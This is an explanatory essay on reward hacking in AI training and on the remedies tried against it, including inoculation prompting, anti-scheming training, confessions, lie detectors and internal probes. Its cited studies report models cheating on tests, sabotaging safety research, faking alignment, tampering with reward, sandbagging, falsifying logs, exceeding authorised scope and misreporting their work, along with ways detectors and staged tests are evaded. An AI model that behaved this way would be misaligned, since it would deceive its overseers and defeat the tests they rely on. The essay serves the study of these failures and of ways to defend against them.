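In programming, automated tests can take the place of human approval, but a model can also learn to pass the tests without writing a correct program. For example, it can end the program with a signal for success before any test runs, or return an object that the computer treats as equal to every expected answer.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models trained in coding environments that the company used for its real products. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores them. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers told a model about tricks for cheating the scoring program, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents describing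 them. They then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding.

Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment". According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the misbehaviour in Anthropic's study included sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and faking agreement with the aims of training. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The reward is no better at identifying good code and the model still cheats, but the cheating no longer leads to wider misbehaviour.

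Replications on public models have produced mixed results. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models. When the instructions described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, but cheating led to other misbehavior inconsistently. The worst of these runs misbehaved in only 4% to 6% of cases on average. However, one of them framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 27% of trials of one scenario, and a model that had learned the tricks from documents did so in 65%.

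Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time. It also misbehaved more in other scenarios, and inoculation prompting reduced this misbehaviour to about the level seen in models that had never learned to cheat. But they note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation, so the benefit may depend on the model or the details of training.

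They also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But these stated beliefs were a poor guide to how later training would change it. Once it had learned to cheat, its average misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

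A remedy may also only appear to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. In Anthropic's later study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well when there was no clear grader. A safety test without an obvious score to win could therefore miss the problem.

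### What the repairs leave unmeasured

The simplest fix is to stop training before true reward falls, which requires the developer to measure true reward. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 78% between two versions of a chatbot. Experts would have to check about 3,200 answers from each version for a drop of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. No amount of checking would be enough to detect a fault that experts can't recognise.

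Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward as the chatbot moves away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't produce a better chatbot at any given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Distance is also a crude guide to harm, since a large change can be harmless and a small one disastrous. As a side effect of the penalty in experiments by Golechha and colleagues, some models that learned to cheat wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models misbehaved less elsewhere, but their cheating would have been harder to spot for anyone monitoring their reasoning.

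Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and rebuild the reward model from them. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k equal stages would add βd ln k to the true reward. With β = 0.5 and d = 4, four stages would add about 2.8. This projection from their curve assumes that the constants stay the same at every stage. New comparisons come from the same kind of judge, so they can make the reward model better at predicting people's judgments, but they can't correct errors in those judgments.

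An ensemble has a similar limit. It combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores, so an answer has to score well on all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Ensembles should help most when the reward models make different mistakes. If the models all learned from judges who trust confident answers, they will probably all overrate confidence.

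A rubric replaces overall approval with a list of specific questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main side effects of a drug. People can answer these more consistently than they can judge overall quality. But the chatbot gets no reward for qualities missing from the list, and it may satisfy an item such as "cites a source" with a source that doesn't support the claim. Developers can also reward honesty separately from the quality of the work, but then they need a proxy for honesty.

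Checkable rewards, such as those based on a program's tests, remove the human judge but can still reward the wrong conduct, even when the check is accurate. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small model on tasks in which it could get more reward by breaking a stated rule than by following it. In one task, the reward counted real work, but the model could do more of it by using an outside service beyond its authorised allowance. Only a quarter of the training tasks offered more reward for such a violation, yet after 128 training updates the model committed one in 97.9% of attempts on a task of this type. In another task, where the reward depended on a report about a software repair, the reported score rose towards its maximum while the repair got worse.

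Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the record contained a rule violation. On 32 new tasks, this model and one trained on the task reward alone both finished all the work, but the first did so without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the second. In theory, the penalty has to exceed the difference in reward between the best rule-breaking strategy and the best permitted one. If those strategies earn 0.9 and 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 is enough.

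Shen could detect every violation because the rules were part of the simulated environment. A developer whose checks miss some violations has to set a larger penalty, as with random audits, but no penalty can deter a lie that neither the program nor the judge can recognise.

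## Training a model to pass tests for covert behaviour

Developers can at least train a model in situations they built themselves, where they know the truth and will recognise a lie. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of this approach, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. "Scheming" means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers counted covert actions as a proxy for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

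OpenAI describes some of the tests in a later post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one, the model has to log values that exceed a required limit, and it can avoid a penalty by falsifying the log. In another, the model learns that if it answers too many questions correctly, its developer may remove some of its abilities and not release it, so it has a reason to get some wrong on purpose.

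The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report breaches, to treat doubtful cases as breaches, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply. OpenAI hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would also behave well in situations unlike those in training. To check this, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total.

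Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although a few serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. Deception was measured differently there, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but one possible reason is that the models could tell when they were being tested.

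### Recognising the test

The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed the passages about testing and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Apollo's Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, notes that the edits changed only part of the behaviour, perhaps because deleting the words doesn't remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

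If a model recognises more tests, its measured rate of covert behaviour can fall even if it is no more honest. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of the others. The measured rate is 8.2% if it recognises a fifth of the tests and 2.8% if it recognises four fifths.

According to Hobbhahn, the anti-scheming training at least doubled evaluation awareness, even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned testing. But o3 would have to recognise nearly all the tests for this to explain its whole improvement. Before training, it acted covertly in 13% of all tests, so its rate in the tests it didn't recognise was at least 13%. If the training changed only how often o3 recognised tests, it would have to recognise about 97% of them to reach its overall rate of 0.4% after training. This calculation assumes that all the tests are equally tempting,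 and it can't rule out that o3 recognised most of them without writing that it had.

Evaluation awareness also increased without any safety training. During an earlier stage of o3's training, which rewarded only capabilities, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. Hobbhahn reports that the version of the model from late in this run regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. OpenAI suggests that thinking about graders may help a model earn a high reward in many kinds of task.

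Later safety training made the evidence harder to interpret. Between the end of that stage and o3's release, the share of log tests with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which.

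### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest measure of how often a model recognises a test is the share of test runs in which its reasoning mentions one. This is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests and risks. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

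Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, showing twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its older ones. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The results also depended on which model had written the real transcripts. All the models were more likely to accept real conversations as real if they came from Claude than if they came from GPT or Gemini.

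Developers with access to a model's internal computations can look there for awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's audits, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that this awareness appears to have shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

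Other developers' models show similar signs. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect safety tests. The percentages for different developers measure different things, so they can't show which model is most aware.

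Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions planted in their materials. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real sessions only approximately.

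peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an effect in the opposite direction. In a task with a tempting way to cheat, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Still, results this different mean that a developer can't correct a test score by a standard amount to allow for awareness.

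Developers have responded by relying less on staged tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment evaluations, and the company now monitors all external use in which the model operates software tools. OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation. But Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that a model in a simulation based on real conversations may notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies from its tools. Astra's written reasoning is also shorter and less informative than its predecessor's, so counting mentions of tests will probably miss more cases of evaluation awareness.

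### Tests that look like real use

How realistic does a test have to be? Suppose a misaligned model gains 4 points by misbehaving in real use and loses 6 by misbehaving in a test, because its developer then withdraws it. If q is the probability that the situation is real, misbehaviour pays when

4q > 6(1 − q),

or when q is above 60%. If tests and real situations are equally common and look identical, q is 50%, so the model behaves well in both.

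Now suppose a telltale sign, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, appears in half the tests and 5% of real situations. When the sign is absent, the probability that the situation is real rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%, and the model misbehaves. But it also misbehaves in the half of the tests that lack the sign, so the developer soon catches it. If 99% of tests contained the sign, the model would misbehave in only 1% of them. The developer would then need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching it, by the rule of three, and the model would misbehave in about 285 of 300 real situations.

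A developer can avoid that harm by testing before release. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who runs N tests and releases the model only if it passes them all. The model can't distinguish tests from real use or remember earlier tests, which the developer could arrange by resetting it to the same state each time. After release, a misaligned model receives a payoff of R for misbehaving and −1 for behaving well. If it is never released, it receives 0.

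Since every situation looks the same to the model, it has to behave well with the same probability, p, in all of them. Its average payoff is its chance of passing every test multiplied by its average payoff after release:

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

This is highest when

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If the model always misbehaved, it would never get released. If it always behaved well, it would gain nothing from release. So it takes a chance. With R = 4, the results are:

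| Number of tests | Behaves well in each situation | Passes every test | Gets released and then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 64% | 17% | 6% |
| 9 | 72% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 19 | 76% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Uncertainty helps the developer in two ways. It leads misaligned models to reveal themselves in testing, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. It also leads those that pass the tests to behave well more often after release, which they call the disciplining effect.

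However many tests the developer runs, discipline never gets this model to behave well more than 80% of the time. If a bad action loses the developer a hundred times what a good action earns, even 98% would be too low, so the developer has to rely on screening. On tasks where bad actions do less harm, it might profit from releasing a misaligned model that behaves well almost 80% of the time. It could encourage this behaviour by running many tests and accepting any model that passes nearly 80% of them. But to give the model a reason to meet that threshold, the developer would have to commit to rejecting models that fall below it, even those it could still profit from releasing.

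If the developer can't erase the model's memory, it can choose the number of tests at random. Suppose it picks a number from 0 to 19 with equal probability. The misaligned model's best strategy is then to misbehave at once, and it escapes detection only if the developer picked zero, a 1 in 20 chance. However, the developer must commit to releasing the model untested whenever it picks zero. Chen and colleagues show that without this commitment, random testing leaves the developer no better off than deciding without any tests.

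Screening can still work when the model sees clues about whether it is being tested. Enough tests will eventually catch a misaligned model, as long as every clue it might see in real use sometimes appears in tests too. Scores on *EvalDetectBench* suggest that current models are far from certain which situations are real. Screening would lose this guarantee if real use contained something that testers could never imitate. A designer can exploit such differences deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel-car software that recognised emissions tests.

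The theory also assumes that the developer recognises every bad action in a test, which Chen and colleagues doubt for long and complex tasks. It also assumes that a misaligned model's goals concern only what happens in real use. But the models in OpenAI's study of warnings seemed to be guessing what a grader wanted. If a model does that everywhere, making tests more realistic won't necessarily reveal what it would do when it thought no one was grading.

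### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model gave up less readily on hard tasks, but OpenAI did not think this made up for the other problems.

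The decision had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI shelved the model just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to block new models that lacked outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was days away. Another incident would therefore have been unusually damaging. OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it didn't lose its whole investment.

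Earlier that month, a good result on a similar test had helped OpenAI sell GPT-6 Astra. The model's launch post advertised a new evaluation, based on lessons from the Hugging Face attack, that tests whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra exceeded its scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

A developer that designs its own tests has a reason to avoid hard ones. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to a developer, but the model has a hidden fault that would cause $400 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $80 million. If a hard test finds the fault, the developer has to cancel the release and earns nothing. If an easy test misses it, the developer releases the model and gains $20 million. It would prefer the hard test only if it had to pay more than $100 million of the harm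 or could repair the fault cheaply enough.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result. It is weak evidence of how often developers choose easy tests, because a release after an easy test attracts no attention.

Further training could also make the next set of results less reliable. OpenAI warns in its post on metagaming that developers who turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests, and then train models to do better on those tests, may select for models that behave well only when the models expect oversight. A later version of GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore pass the tests that this version failed and still be no more honest. Results from tests that OpenAI had kept out of training would be better evidence, especially if someone with no stake in the release had chosen the tests.

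## Rewarding honesty through confessions and lie detectors

Developers could try to correct a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's reported tendency to misdescribe its own work by rewarding honesty. Researchers have tested two proxies for honesty. One is to have the model report on its own conduct and a judge score the report for honesty. The other is to use a detector to check the model's internal activity or its statements for signs of lying.

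### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the first method. Training has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a reward model scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A new instruction asks the model for a confession. The model lists everything its answer should have done, states whether it did each thing, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements.
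3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. The first score changes how the model answers, and the second changes how it confesses.

Keeping the scores separate changes what it pays the model to admit. Suppose a model has cheated to get a program past its tests. The answer earns 10 points if the cheating stays hidden. The confession earns 2 points if the judge accepts it as honest, and the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. The average rewards are:

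| Rule | Model admits cheating | Model denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| The answer keeps its reward | 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The model does far better by lying under the first rule, but slightly better by telling the truth under the second. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the second rule to an anonymous tip line that rewards callers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the misconduct.

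Developers must also keep the confession's reward out of the answer's reward. Otherwise, the model might learn to cheat in order to have something easy to confess.

### Why admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it

The judge of a confession can make mistakes, just like the judge of an answer. Barak and colleagues allow for such mistakes but argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even if it isn't the easiest way to earn the answer reward.

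In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem. It has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing them by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time. The model then does better by admitting that it cheated if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. That should be achievable, because the model can point to the part of the program that cheats, and checking one specific admission is easier for the judge than searching a whole program for faults.

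OpenAI tested this argument by training a model against a weak judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge became worse at recognising failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had failed to comply.

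The argument is weaker for subtle faults, which are harder to demonstrate than a miscounted sentence. Suppose a model has distorted a measurement in a way that takes a page to explain. Suppose also that the judge would misunderstand a confession and mark it down 5% of the time, but would notice an omission only 1% of the time. The model would then earn the reward more often by staying silent (99%) than by confessing (95%).

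With a bonus of just over 4% for admitting a serious fault, the model would again get more reward for admitting the fault than for hiding it. If the judge recognised only a fifth of such admissions, the bonus would have to be about five times as large. The judge would also have to tell serious faults from trivial ones, or the model could collect the bonus by confessing to trivial ones.

### What the confessions missed

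OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations unlike those in training. The tests were designed to provoke the model to scheme, cheat, break instructions and invent facts. In 4.4% of cases on average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess.

That figure measures unconfessed violations as a share of all cases, not of all violations. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it confessed to about 91% of its violations, but if it did so in a fifth of cases, it confessed to 78%.

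OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is plausible, but a model that pretended not to have noticed its mistake could look much the same. OpenAI also describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation.

Barak and colleagues later analysed a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training made the model more likely to admit when its misbehaviour meant it had failed to meet one of its objectives. But its confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In this test, the developer will not release the model if it scores above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit. A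 developer most needs to know the motive, because a model that can't answer the questions needs a different remedy from one that hides its ability.

Confessions may also miss problems that no one thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues expect a model's written reasoning to reveal more of these problems, because it doesn't follow a fixed form. In their early comparisons, a monitoring program that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

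The confession judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, so OpenAI could train confessions in every environment it uses for its products. Barak and colleagues favour this, partly because if OpenAI trained confessions only in special safety exercises, the model might learn to confess only there.

### Leaving honesty out of the reward

Most training on checkable tasks rewards success and ignores whether the model admits failure. To measure the consequences, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The model already admitted many of its failures before this training. They repeated the training 20 times with different random choices.

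The resulting models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of them, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Half the models admitted failure more often than the original and half less often, so the average fell only from 68% to 63%. The models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures.

The differences could arise late in training. In one test, the researchers resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the randomness in the answers it wrote. The ten finished models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest range in eight such tests. Admission rates also varied widely in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, though their puzzle-solving varied more as well.

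Feng and colleagues found one way a reward for success can discourage admissions of failure. An honest admission appears only in a failed answer, and training makes everything in a failed answer less likely, including the admission. When they shielded the admission from this effect in a small pilot, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points on average. Shielding did not reliably make the rate more consistent between runs, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

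They then tried the same kind of training with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." The phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% between runs when nothing in the request determined whether the model should use it. When a marker in the request showed whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 finished models followed the rule perfectly. The comparison suggests that developers who want reliable admissions should train for them explicitly, although a marker is much easier for a model to recognise than its own mistake.

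Developers may be able to spot some dangerous rewards before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to predict whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. Its experiments cover small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics.

### A reviewer that cannot change the answers

In OpenAI's method, the same network writes the answer and the confession, so training it to confess could still affect its answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding a small set of extra weights that are switched on only after the model has answered. These weights make the model take the role of an honest reviewer of its own work, and switching them off restores the original model exactly.

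They tested the reviewer on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in its reward and to deny doing so. For example, one bias favoured answers that mentioned a country's population for no reason. When asked directly, the model never admitted to exploiting the biases. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others.

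An ordinary copy of Llama that had no information about the biases flagged 46.1% of the affected answers from the text alone. The reviewer's advantage over this copy suggests that it had access to information in the original model. It often named the specific bias in its written reviews, and it did equally well when Dietz and colleagues left cheating and related topics out of its training. But they trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for a review.

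No one used the reviewer's verdicts to reward the model. If they did, the reviewer might not stay accurate, because the model would gain from producing faults that the reviewer overlooked.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested that risk in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They studied a developer with expensive expert evaluators, who recognise lies, and cheaper evaluators, who prefer a lie to the truth unless someone warns them. The developer has experts label a few answers, uses those labels to train a lie detector, and runs the detector on all the other answers. An expert then reviews any answer it flags.

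The detector was a probe, a simple statistical model whose input is the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations that they built with other AI models. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a lie that directly contradicts the information given to the model. In one conversation, an app's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

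Cundy and Gleave simulated the evaluators' choices. They assigned 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a detected lie. Under the usual formula for such choices, evaluators prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% instead of 12%, which doesn't match its formula.) Cundy and Gleave then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on these choices and had GPT-4o count the lies in the models' answers. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

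The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy and on the training method. With a method called GRPO, the model writes several new answers to each request and learns from the reward model's score for each. With DPO, it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and writes nothing new. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the training data | Lies in the trained model's answers |
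|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time, and the detector missed nearly all of their lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time when the detector had realistic accuracy.

A simple calculation of rewards would not have predicted this. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns an average of

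2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

That exceeds the 1 point for the truth only if t is less than a third. At 57%, a random lie earns about 0.3 points, so a model that chose its lies at random should do better by telling the truth. But GRPO lets the model try many answers and learn which kinds of lie escape detection, and those earn close to 2 points each. The developer therefore needs to know how often the detector would catch the lies the model can learn to tell, which may be much less often than it catches those in the training data.

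Confessions also work only if the judge or detector is harder to satisfy with a lie than with the truth, even after the model has searched for a lie that works. Penalties on a model's visible reasoning can fail to meet this condition too, because they can remove the signs of misbehaviour while the misbehaviour continues.

### Accuracy, false alarms and distance

A developer can make a detector catch more lies by setting it to flag answers more readily, but it will then flag more truthful answers too. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a setting meant to flag 1% of truthful answers caught about 91% of lies, and one meant to flag 0.1% caught about 68%. For 100,000 truthful answers, the 0.1% setting would save about 900 expert reviews. But it would also put the detector in the range where models trained with GRPO learned to lie, so a developer trying to save money could easily choose the wrong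 setting.

With the less accurate detector, the share of lies fell towards zero when there was a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on reward models, a similar penalty worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty may have helped more here because the starting model was already fairly honest, so staying close to it preserved some of that honesty.

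Cundy and Gleave suggest that the more accurate detector may have worked partly because it missed too few lies for the reward model to learn how highly undetected lies were rated. When they used a more powerful reward model, the trained models generally lied more at the same detector accuracy. They warn that larger models might learn from fewer examples and so need even better detectors. But detectors that read a model's internal activity also become more accurate in larger models. The experiments showed no clear trend with model size, though they used only one dataset and fairly small models.

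Many of the deceptive models' lies scored just below the detector's alarm threshold but well above the usual score for a truthful answer. A lower threshold would catch these lies but also cause more false alarms.

### Rewarding corrections with internal probes

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging experiment from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The researchers wanted Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history.

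Their system uses four probes. The first finds factual claims in the model's answer, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for high scores. Corrections must also be readable and relevant.

During training, the reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't raise its score by changing its own internal activity unless it also changes what it writes.

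False claims fell by 58%, but most of the improvement came from using the probes while the model was answering:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

Without corrections in the text, the reduction was 31%. An untrained model achieved about the same reduction when the system inserted corrections as the model wrote. So training helped, but the 58% figure doesn't measure how much more truthful training made the model's unaided answers.

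The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't just saying less. But the probes still caught only 56% of its false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

The main argument for probes is that they cost less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check facts on the web during the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while using the probes cost about $3,800. But the probes were trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also graded the final results. If Gemini consistently accepted a certain kind of false claim, training could reward those claims and the results would not reveal it. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

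They conclude that the model learned to make good corrections more easily than it learned to evade the probes, but say further training could change that. The model also had less to gain from evasion than in Cundy and Gleave's setting. A correction that evaded the probe earned no more reward than a real one with the same score, whereas an undetected lie in Cundy and Gleave's setting earned twice as much as the truth.

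Penalties for cheating can also lower the reward for honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on programming tasks, one based on a detector and the other on self-reports. Late in training, the cheating rates were almost the same, at 1.0% with the detector and 0.8% with self-reports. But honest, successful programs received an average suspicion score of 0.30 from self-reports and 0.007 from the detector. At the penalty strength used, the self-report scores lowered the reward for these programs by an average of 0.6 points. The models trained with self-reports also produced a smaller share of honest, successful programs, 16.8% compared with 21.5%, though that difference could be due to chance.

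### Should developers train on a detector or save it for checking?

Some researchers think developers should never train on a detector, because they will need it to check the finished model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues for this using the example of a developer with a list of training ideas. Each idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model (one that shares the developer's aims). The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

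If the developer tests 100 finished models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones will pass and so will 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be aligned. Suppose instead that the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, and that a small change is enough for a misaligned model to pass. MacDermott expects that nearly every model would then pass, so a model that passes would still be about 10% likely to be aligned. He presents this second figure as a judgement about how training works, not a proof.

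Checking only at the end is expensive. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does. If the developer uses two tests of this quality and their errors are independent, a model that passes both is 90% likely to be aligned, but the developer has to train about eleven to get one. Poor tests help much less. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

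One reader objected that the training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the developer's first attempt is 50% likely to be aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second is only 10% likely to be aligned. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third is about 1% likely to be aligned. Each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas works, so a developer who keeps trying until something passes will probably release a misaligned model.

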